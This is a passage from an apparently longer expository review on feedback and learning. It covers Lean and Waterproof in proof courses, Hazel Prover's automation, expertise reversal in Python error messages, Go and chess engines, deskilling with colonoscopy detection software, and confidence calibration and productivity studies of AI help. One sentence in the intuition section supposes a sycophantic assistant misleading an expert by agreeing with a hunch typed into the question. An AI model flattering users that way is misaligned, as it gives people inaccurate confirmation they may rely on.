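If P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true. For example, if it is raining, and rain makes the street wet, then the street is wet. Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara (2025), in *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, use this statement to explain how Lean works. A complete proof takes three lines:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) : P → (P → Q) → Q := by
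  intro hP
  intro hPQ
  exact hPQ hP
```

The top line is the statement. `Prop` tells Lean that P and Q are propositions, and each arrow means "implies". The three lines below it are tactics, which are commands that carry out steps of a proof. Before the student types any of them, Lean displays the goal after the symbol ⊢:

```
P Q : Prop
⊢ P → (P → Q) → Q
```

To prove an implication, a mathematician assumes the left side and proves the right side. The tactic `intro hP` does this, and names the assumption that P is true `hP`. The next tactic, `intro hPQ`, does the same for the assumption that P implies Q. The display is now:

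```
P Q : Prop
hP : P
hPQ : P → Q
⊢ Q
```

A proof assistant shows students which facts are available and what remains to prove. Beginners often lose track of both. *Teaching Mathematics Using Lean and Controlled Natural Language* (Massot, 2024) calls this kind of display tremendously useful to students and notes that a teacher can't practically reproduce it on a blackboard.

Suppose the student now tries to finish with `exact hP`, which offers `hP` as a proof of the goal. Lean rejects it:

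```
Type mismatch
  hP
has type
  P
but is expected to have type
  Q
```

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, so this error is similar to the error mypy gave for the age program. It means that `hP` proves P, while the goal is Q. The student learns that knowing P is not enough, but the message doesn't mention `hPQ`, the fact that would help.

One repair is `exact hPQ hP`, which applies the implication to the proof of P to produce a proof of Q. Another starts with `apply hPQ`, which changes the goal from Q to P, since P implies Q and it is therefore enough to prove P. The student can then type `exact hP`, the same line that failed before, and Lean accepts it because the goal is now P. The display then shows that no goals remain.

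### What the feedback leaves out

Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is a good idea. Suppose a student knows that P is true and wants to prove "P or Q". The tactic `left` changes the goal to P, and `right` changes it to Q. Both are valid because proving either side is enough. But after `right`, the student has to prove Q while knowing nothing about Q, and Lean gives no error message. Massot calls such steps irreversible and wants students to learn to tell them from routine ones, such as `intro`. In *Human Machine Collaboration*, Yan considers it an advantage that Lean makes students identify a proof strategy at the start. However, Lean's display does not show why one strategy is more promising than another.

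Students can also finish a proof without understanding it. After the two `intro` lines above, only two named facts are left to combine, so a student who tried a few tactics on each would soon find a way to finish. Like an automatic grader, Lean accepts a lucky guess as well as a reasoned step. *Hazel Prover* (Keenan, Kheterpal and colleagues, 2026) cites a course with another classroom proof assistant in which 21% of students said they could complete some exercises by clicking at random.

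The goal display may narrow a student's attention. *Interactive theorem provers for university mathematics* (Iannone and Thoma, 2023) quotes a regular Lean user who described looking only at the next thing to prove: "sometimes I don't see the whole picture of the proof". On paper, the same student looked at the whole argument. But the student also credited Lean with the useful habit of checking special cases, such as 2 being an even prime.

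### Volunteers who write clearer proofs

The best-known comparison comes from a first-year course taught by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who also ran voluntary Lean workshops. In *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN*, Thoma and Iannone (2021) analysed 36 handwritten proofs, seven by students who attended the workshops regularly and 29 by students who did not. Students had to decide whether every multiple of a perfect number is abundant, and prove it if so. A number is perfect if its divisors add up to exactly twice the number, and abundant if they add up to more. For example, 6 is perfect because its divisors, 1, 2, 3 and 6, add up to 12.

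The claim fails for the perfect number itself, but it holds for every larger multiple. If n is perfect and k is at least 2, multiplying each divisor of n by k gives divisors of kn that add up to 2kn. The number 1 also divides kn and is not among them, so the divisors of kn add up to at least 2kn + 1.

Six of the seven Lean users wrote a valid proof, some with minor inaccuracies, compared with seven of the other 29 students. Thoma and Iannone were more interested in how students wrote, so they compared proofs with the same score. The Lean users introduced their symbols carefully, wrote in full sentences and often divided the argument into smaller goals. One split it into lemmas, which are intermediate results with their own proofs. Some of the other students wrote valid proofs as a string of equations and inequalities without explanation. Comparing proofs with equal scores makes it less likely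 that the Lean users' style was only a by-product of solving the problem.

Some of the difference may still have existed before the workshops. In a test in the second week of teaching, Lean users averaged 7.8 and the other students 7.1. Thoma and Iannone concluded that the Lean users had not started out as higher achievers, because this difference was not significant. But only 18 of the 157 students compared were Lean users, and the reported test statistic corresponds to a d of about 0.4 in their favour. The sample was too small to rule out a head start of that size. The workshops also gave these students extra hours of mathematics with their professor. Lean users did better in the final exam, but attendance accounted for only about 6% of the variation in exam scores.

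Precision can also hinder students. The only Lean user who failed the task, whom the researchers call Luke, became absorbed in notation and never tried an example. In a later paper, the researchers quote a student with the same pseudonym, who had noticed that early in a problem "rigour is not the most important point". Trying to make everything rigorous at once had slowed this student in finding solutions.

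Bottoni and colleagues made a similar comparison at the University of Zurich, where they offered weekly 45-minute Lean sessions to a first-year course of 78 students. Twelve showed interest, seven came and five stayed. These five averaged 46 out of 60 in the final exam, while 52 other students averaged 34.9. The difference is statistically significant, but people who keep up an optional class through a stressful first semester may be unusually keen or able. One of the five already had a degree in informatics and had written mathematics in Lean before. The groups had similar averages on the first exercise sheet, 18.7 and 18.2 out of 20, but most students got nearly full marks, so the sheet is a poor measure of differences in ability.

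The researchers also interviewed the five Lean users and four other students and gave them proof tasks. The Lean users averaged 28.8 out of 48 and the others averaged 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the student who already knew Lean, the Lean users' average drops to 26.3.

### Why most students stop

Both comparisons leave out the many students who did not engage with Lean. In Buzzard's course, only 18 of 300 students came to the workshops regularly. Iannone and Thoma asked the cohort why they had not engaged with Lean and received 99 questionnaires, in which students could give several reasons. The most common were lack of time (49 mentions), the difficulty of the language (23) and lack of interest (14). The first two overlap, since a harder language takes longer to learn. One student wrote that "using Lean is just like talking math in French", and at least eight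 saw no connection between writing Lean code and writing a proof on paper.

These students took the course in 2018, when there were few learning materials for Lean. Better materials have appeared since, but syntax remains a problem. In *Interactive Theorem Provers for Proof Education*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and Milano (2025) studied students' experiences with Coq (now called Rocq) and compared developing proofs in Coq, in Lean and by traditional methods. They concluded that both tools can help students develop proof skills, but that complex syntax and unclear error messages can hinder learning. Proofs also became longer and more explicit than on paper, which can make them seem harder.

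In an exercise from Zurich, students had to prove that if x² + 5y = y² + 5x, then x = y or x + y = 5. By hand, this takes one line of algebra, because the equation rearranges to (x − y)(x + y − 5) = 0. A Lean version in the paper takes about 25 lines, most of which name a rule such as a + b = b + a. Lean has tactics that do this algebra automatically, but students have to know they exist. A beginner who gets stuck here is struggling with the names of rules rather than the mathematics.

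If the students who stay with Lean are the strongest or most motivated, their results are weak evidence about other students. Thoma and Iannone acknowledge that a compulsory Lean course might benefit only high achievers. For a student who already struggles with proofs, the difficulty of learning an unfamiliar programming language could outweigh the benefit of precise feedback.

### Making the proof look like paper

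Even students who learn the language may not be able to use the skill elsewhere. Patrick Massot of Université Paris-Saclay taught first-year students with ordinary Lean for two years. In the slides *Teaching mathematics using Lean* (Massot, 2025), he reports that they liked it, but that transfer to paper "was disappointing". He attributes much of the difficulty to the distance between Lean's commands and the sentences of a written proof. He therefore built Verbose Lean, which accepts controlled natural language, meaning a small set of fixed English or French phrases. These lines come from two versions of the same proof about limits:

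| Ordinary Lean | Verbose Lean |
|---|---|
| `intro ε ε_pos` | Fix ε > 0 |
| `use N` | Let's prove that N works |
| `exact Hu n n_ge` | We conclude by Hu applied to n using that n ≥ N |

The phrases look like ordinary mathematical writing, but they are as rigid as any programming language. Massot says they are slightly harder to write than Lean's usual commands. He accepts the extra difficulty because students practise sentences that also belong in a paper proof. Heather Macbeth of Fordham University describes a different approach in *A calculational intro to proof* (Macbeth, 2023). Her commands still look like code, but she customized Lean so that the goals appear in the same order as in a written proof.

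Waterproof, developed at Eindhoven University of Technology, also uses controlled natural language. Wemmenhove, Arends and colleagues (2022), in *Waterproof*, noticed that students had begun to use its phrases in handwritten work, which made the logic clearer. Otte, Bos and colleagues (2026), in *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course*, compared 80 students at Utrecht University. Sixteen had completed at least five exercises in Waterproof, 18 were in the same two classes but had used it little or not at all, and 46 were in five classes without it. They counted particular steps in a proof that all the students wrote by hand in a quiz.

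| Average number of steps per student | Active users | Same classes, little or no use | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific value to prove that one exists | 2.31 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Splits the argument into cases | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Announces a case | 4.31 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Checks that a value belongs to the right set | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The active users' proofs were more explicit, but their quiz grades were not significantly higher after controlling for school grades and a pretest. Otte and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme did not reward the extra detail. The counts may partly reflect how much of the proof students completed, because the model answer names three specific values and a student who gave up halfway would name fewer.

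The two teachers who used Waterproof had worked with proof assistants themselves, so their teaching may also have encouraged explicit proofs. Students in their classes who barely used the software wrote much like students in other classes, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they may have been weaker to begin with. Among students of mathematics with physics, those who barely used Waterproof averaged 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 7.2 for active users and 6.8 for students in the other classes. These averages come from groups of 4, 5 and 14 students.

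In the final exam, one active user wrote a proof in Dutch with the structure that Waterproof enforces in English, including a separate line to confirm that a chosen value belonged to the right set. The researchers selected this proof as one of the clearest cases of transfer, so it shows that transfer can happen but not how common it is.

Students may also omit on paper the steps that a tool doesn't require. *Waterproof Editor* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison in which Waterproof users introduced variables and announced their goals more often than other students, but were more likely to forget to check that a value belonged to the right set. The developers traced the omission to a feature of Waterproof and improved that feature. In Utrecht, active users made this check more often than the others. The exercises and students were different, so the improvement may not be the reason, but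 both results are consistent with students doing on paper what the software required of them.

Active Waterproof users were less satisfied than other students with the feedback they got in the course. Yet the software produces many error messages, and the survey asked students to count feedback from tools. Otte and colleagues suggest that students may not regard error messages as feedback. Another possibility is that the messages left them wanting an explanation from a person.

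### When the software does too much

Proof assistants can do routine steps automatically, which saves time but removes practice. One of the Zurich students said they spent most of the exam manipulating algebra and sums, which they usually left to `simp`, a tactic that simplifies expressions. The most direct evidence on how this automation affects transfer comes from Keenan and colleagues, who changed the amount of it between two courses at the University of Michigan.

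Students use Hazel Prover, a classroom proof assistant, to prove facts about short programs. One program, `echo`, repeats every item in a list, so [3, 5] becomes [3, 3, 5, 5]. To prove by induction that the result is always twice as long as the original, a student proves it for the empty list, then proves that if it holds for a list, it still holds after adding one item. In each part, the student has to work out step by step what the program does.

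The version that 25 undergraduates used in autumn 2025 highlighted in green every expression it could evaluate. If a student double-clicked on `echo([])`, for example, the software replaced it with `[]`, the empty list. In the exam, students had to write an induction proof on paper. They scored lower than students in the four earlier semesters on almost every part, and many left the last part of the proof blank. In a survey, 48% said they could complete exercises by clicking at random.

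For the next course, the designers removed the green highlighting. Students now had to select `echo([])` themselves, type what it becomes and press a button to check the answer. Only 15% of this group said that random clicking would work, and far fewer left the last part of the exam question blank. Their scores were similar to those from before the software was introduced. Activity logs suggest that writing the steps made students more confident in them. Students often deleted correct steps in the first version, but no student deleted a step in the second.

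The comparison has several weaknesses. The second course had only 16 students, and they were graduates. Scores on other problems suggested they were not much stronger than the undergraduates, and both groups got the same induction question. But earlier semesters had different questions, so the low scores in autumn 2025 may partly reflect a harder exam. The survey percentages correspond to about ten of 21 students and two of 13, which is too few to rule out chance.

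The explanation is still plausible, because it matches the programming trials. The first version supplied each step, while the second checked steps the student supplied. Both versions were deterministic and applied the same rules, so accurate feedback alone would not explain the difference in exam results. Keenan and colleagues conclude that the work in the software has to resemble the work on paper, and that similar notation is not enough. This requirement is stricter than Massot's, because a student could click through a proof written in perfect English.

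Verbose Lean's `help` command suggests next steps and inserts the one the student clicks, so it could have the same problem. Massot feared that students would use it constantly instead of thinking about the goal, but did not see this happen in class.

### Adding a language model

A language model can take over much more of a proof than green highlighting does. Bottoni and colleagues disabled GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, during their sessions because it made some exercises too easy. Its suggestions sometimes failed then, but current models can write complete Lean proofs for exercises at this level. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a student who gets a proof from a model is better protected from mistakes than one who gets an ordinary chat explanation. But the check doesn't make the student think about the proof. A ready-made proof would probably teach students as little as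 ready-made code seemed to in the programming trials.

*LeanTutor* (2026) describes another way to combine the two, an AI tutor that hides Lean behind natural language. This could help students who give up because of the syntax, and the tutor could explain what Lean's messages leave out, such as why `right` was a poor choice. But writing out the steps seems to have helped students in Michigan, and students would get less of that practice if the model filled in missing steps when translating their sentences into Lean.

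Teachers may decide that students need less practice with routine steps. Keenan and colleagues suggest that as models and proof assistants automate simple proofs, learning to plan a proof and write a specification may become more valuable than learning to produce such proofs by hand. More automation could also let students work on larger and more realistic problems, but teachers would then need another way to find out what students can do themselves. The Michigan team might have missed the problem with their first version if students had not had to write a proof on paper.

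## Do experts need different feedback from novices?

Research on teaching predicts that experts learn best with less explanation than novices need. Studies of error messages have not found this pattern so far, though few have looked for it. Outside programming, mathematicians and professional Go players seem to have learned a lot from software that explains almost nothing. In Poland, however, experienced endoscopists found fewer growths on their own after they started working with an AI that only marked suspicious spots on a screen.

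### The expertise reversal effect

Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed experiments in which teaching methods that worked very well for beginners lost their benefit, or even did harm, when more experienced learners used them. The usual explanation involves working memory, which holds the few things a person can think about at once. Beginners have to keep track of many separate facts, and guidance lightens that load. Experts have already combined the facts into larger units, called schemas, in long-term memory, so reading the guidance and comparing it with what they already know takes effort and teaches them nothing. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, notes that the findings fit research, begun in the 1960s, on how the best teaching method depends on the learner.

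For the age program, the theory favours the chat reply for beginners, who need to be told that `input()` always gives text. It favours mypy's message for experts, because a programmer with ten years' experience needs only the line number and the words `str` and `int`.

The effect may be weaker for error messages than for lessons. A programmer can stop reading a message as soon as the fault is clear, while a student usually has to follow a lesson to the end.

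### A test with Python errors

Moraru and colleagues tested the idea directly at Delft University of Technology. They recruited 103 people online who already knew some Python, and classed 38 as novices and 65 as experts based on eight multiple-choice questions and their years of experience. Each person had three attempts to fix one faulty program of at most 60 lines. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either Python's standard error message or one of two versions rewritten by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The concise version suggested what to check or change. The scaffolded version gave a claim about the fault, the grounds for that claim and the steps to take.

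| Repaired the program | Standard message | Concise rewrite | Scaffolded rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Experts | 15 of 22 (68%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

Expertise reversal predicts that scaffolding helps novices most, but in this study the novices did worst with it and the experts did best. The groups are far too small to establish the opposite pattern, since one more success would have raised the novices' scaffolded result by eight points. The thesis's discussion describes the experts' gain from scaffolding as significant, but its summary reports no significant improvement in performance. The counts support the summary, because chance could produce a difference as large as 19 of 21 against 15 of 22.

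Much of the experts' apparent gain came from a single program. Its standard message pointed to the wrong line, while both rewrites pointed to the right one. Two of six experts fixed the program with the standard message, compared with five of six with the concise rewrite and four of five with the scaffolded one. On the other three programs, 13 of 16 experts succeeded with the standard message, the same as with the concise rewrite. The rewrites may therefore have helped experts mainly by locating the mistake more accurately.

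Both groups rated the concise version better than the standard message on several measures, including tone. Experts also found it easier to understand and more useful for recognizing the underlying error. Novices did not prefer the scaffolded version, even though it was designed for beginners. Moraru and colleagues suggest that the extra text overwhelmed the novices, but add that some of them were probably intermediate programmers. Someone in the first week of a course might need the scaffolding more.

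The first Aalto course had also provided tentative evidence that AI feedback helps experienced programmers more than beginners. An explanation of an error is useful only to someone who can act on it, and experts may be better at that. Neither study measured learning, the outcome that expertise reversal mostly concerns.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

Experienced programmers often sense that a line is wrong before any tool reports it. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of people such as firefighters, disagreed for years about how far to trust such feelings. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that trustworthy intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people must be able to learn those regularities through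 long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking individual shares meets neither well, even when the person doing it feels confident.

Programming languages and formal logic are extremely regular, and compilers, type checkers and proof assistants report within seconds whether a line follows the rules. An expert's sense that a type is wrong therefore has a good basis. These tools don't check whether a program suits its purpose. For example, mypy accepts the version of the age program that prints 411. To learn to judge whether a program suits its purpose, programmers need feedback from tests, colleagues and users, some of which arrives months later.

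A chat assistant can comment at once on purpose and design, which no fixed rule covers, but its feedback is less clear because a correct comment and an invented one can look the same. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, borrowed from the physician Lewis Thomas. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to check. The patients did fall ill, but only because the doctor had not washed his hands between them. A sycophantic assistant could mislead an expert more mildly, by agreeing with a hunch that the expert had typed into the question.

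### Mathematicians who formalize their own work

Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading number theorists, asked for strict feedback on a proof so intricate that he doubted anyone else had checked the details. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces. In December 2020, Scholze publicly challenged users of proof assistants to verify it. A group led by Johan Commelin did this in Lean and called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They had checked the part that worried Scholze most by June 2021 and finished the whole theorem in July 2022.

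Formalizing the proof turned up only small slips, but it taught Scholze why the argument worked, as he described in a progress report on the blog of Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project. To verify one step, the group had to formalize some geometry of convex shapes. That work showed him that the core of the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin also found that a simpler ingredient could replace a complicated one from earlier literature.

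Lean's display of the current goal also helped. Scholze had struggled to keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once, but Commelin could formalize it with only the next step or two in view. A student interviewed by Iannone and Thoma complained that this narrow view hid the whole picture. Scholze already had the whole picture and needed help with the details, so the same feature could help an expert and hinder a learner.

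In 2023, Terence Tao used Lean to formalize a short paper on inequalities. Lean rejected one step, and Tao found that a formula in the proof divides by zero in one small case, which was easy to fix. Lean's message did not explain the problem, but someone who had written the proof could work it out from the condition Lean required.

These accounts come from enthusiasts who finished their projects, and nobody has compared them with mathematicians who spent the same time rereading their proofs on paper. Scholze also did not write the Lean code. The insights came partly from discussing the proof with the people who did, so the experiment combined a strict checker with a conversation between experts.

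### Training with chess and Go engines

A game engine explains even less than Lean does. It gives a player only a score or a winning probability and the moves it rates highest. Professional Go players gained access to such programs in 2017, soon after AlphaGo had beaten the best human players. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after one program's release with the moves the program would have chosen. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release. They improved most in the opening, and younger players improved more than older ones.

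Memorized openings could explain part of this gain. A player can copy the engine's first 30 moves without understanding them, but can't rely on copying late in the game, when nearly every position is new. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers seven decades of professional Go and suggests that players did more than copy. After superhuman programs appeared, players tried more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves tended to be good. Both studies compare periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes in how professionals trained may have contributed.

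*Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) found that stronger chess players benefited more from AI feedback than weaker ones. It studied 52,000 people on an online platform where players can ask an engine to analyse a finished game. Players asked more often after winning than after losing, although analysing losses was followed by better play and analysing wins by worse play. Stronger players requested more analysis and were more likely to request it after a loss. These differences widened the skill gap.

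The chess results fit half of the theory behind expertise reversal. A strong player who sees the score fall after a move can usually work out the reason, such as a weakened king, and remember it, while a beginner has no schema to connect the score to. The results don't show the other half, that an explanation would have slowed the strong players down.

### Endoscopists who worked with an AI detector

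During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the video and gives minimal feedback, marking suspected growths on the screen without explanation or conversation.

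Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how unaided detection changed at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Once the software was introduced, the centres used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

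| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to turn into cancer, averaged about the same number per examination in both periods.

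This was an observational study, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, which would be expected if those initial rates were partly due to luck. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

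The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Randomized trials have usually found that detection software raises the adenoma detection rate, yet the Polish doctors found slightly fewer adenomas with it than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because working with AI had already made their doctors worse at unaided examinations. A simpler possibility is that something in the second period, such as the workload or the patients, lowered detection both with and without AI.

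If the software did cause the drop, forgetting is unlikely to be the reason. Three months is a short time after 28 years, and the doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who come to rely on the software may be less motivated and attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when detection software was on. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the software off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied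 that their study was designed to generate hypotheses.

Later studies have not found a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using detection software. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

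| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. This is the milder form of expertise reversal, in which help stops being useful to experts. Neither group's detection without the software changed significantly, though for the experienced doctors the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

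The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the software had been removed, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it, so a loss of attention could be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it. Other evidence varies in quality but points away from lasting harm. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which defends a long-term study by Okumura and colleagues, reports no evidence of deskilling but urges caution because doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who first learned with detection software got better results in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

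The Polish study's result is uncertain, but it weakens the idea that feedback protects skill as long as it is short. A mark on an endoscopist's screen is as brief as a chess engine's score. But a chess player sees the score after choosing a move, and a compiler checks a line that the programmer has already written. The endoscopist may see the mark before finding the growth, so it can replace the search instead of correcting it.

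Detection software could give endoscopists feedback on the growths they miss. They send the growths they remove to a laboratory and learn whether they were right about them, but they may not hear about a missed growth until years later, if at all. If the software hid its marks until the doctor had inspected a stretch of bowel, it would reveal some of those misses within minutes. None of these studies tested this.

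## Which feedback leaves people with accurate confidence?

Programmers who feel sure that a repair works, or who trust a tool's report, will probably not check any further. Whether that is wise depends on their calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. AI help often improves people's work without improving their judgement of it, and long explanations make people trust an answer more without helping them spot wrong ones. Tools that apply fixed rules can lead people to trust them too little, because developers who see too many false alarms start to ignore real faults. Nobody seems to have compared people's calibration under the two kinds of feedback, so most of the evidence comes from studies of one kind or the other.

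### How to measure calibration

Suppose a programmer repairs 100 programs and states after each one how likely the repair is to work. Someone then tests all 100.

| Stated confidence | Repairs | Repairs that worked | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The programmer is well calibrated at 50% but overconfident at 70% and 90%. Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

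(20 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 20) ÷ 100 = 13 percentage points

This measure ignores direction, so too much doubt counts the same as too much confidence.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. Of the 100 repairs, 63 worked, so a programmer who said "63%" every time would have an error of zero but couldn't use those ratings to choose which repairs to test again. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in the right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The programmer in the table has an AUC of about 0.59.

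### Do people know how well they did?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. In their second experiment, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per question, and 207 worked without AI. The researchers offered everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own score.

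| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate afterwards | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by almost the same amount, so the groups with and without AI were about equally overconfident. The first experiment had made AI look worse, but it had no control group of its own. Fernandes and colleagues compared its 246 AI users with about 3,500 people from an older study, who had overestimated themselves less. The second experiment is the fairer comparison, but the researchers excluded 43 of 250 people from the group without AI and only five of 250 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

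AI users were more confident in their wrong answers than the control group was, which could make them less likely to recheck those answers. However, they also gave fewer wrong answers and were no worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In both experiments, AI users who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

The size of the overestimate depends on the model. GPT-4o got about 13.7 questions right when it worked alone, so people who copied its answers and guessed they had 17 right were overconfident. Current models are much stronger. Someone who copied from a model that got 19 right and still guessed 17 would be underconfident, even though their ability to judge their own work hadn't changed.

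People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would solve on a final test. On average, people in every group solved more than they predicted, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the five groups in these gaps and in discrimination could easily be due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that AI help has little effect on how accurately people judge their results, whether a task makes them overconfident or underconfident.

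### Do people know how much the AI helped?

People can also misjudge how much a tool contributes to their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, which took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned nearly every task to either allow or forbid AI tools. Developers could use compilers and tests in both cases.

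Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect match). They also recorded the times themselves, task by task, so the slowdown was visible in their own records. But they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it. A developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

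Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort. That may have made the work seem to take less time, but the trial did not test this explanation.

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, they estimated a 4% reduction,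 with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The pay also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI might have helped most.

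Technical workers may still overestimate how much they gain from AI, even if it no longer slows them down. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The survey had no measured times to compare with the answers, so it does not show how large the true gains were.

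People also misjudge how much time AI saves on much simpler tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and other people did them.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
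| With a chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long they would take without AI but greatly underestimated how long they would take with a chatbot. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a request, which averaged 49 seconds. On the easier version of each task, using the chatbot took ten seconds longer than working without it.

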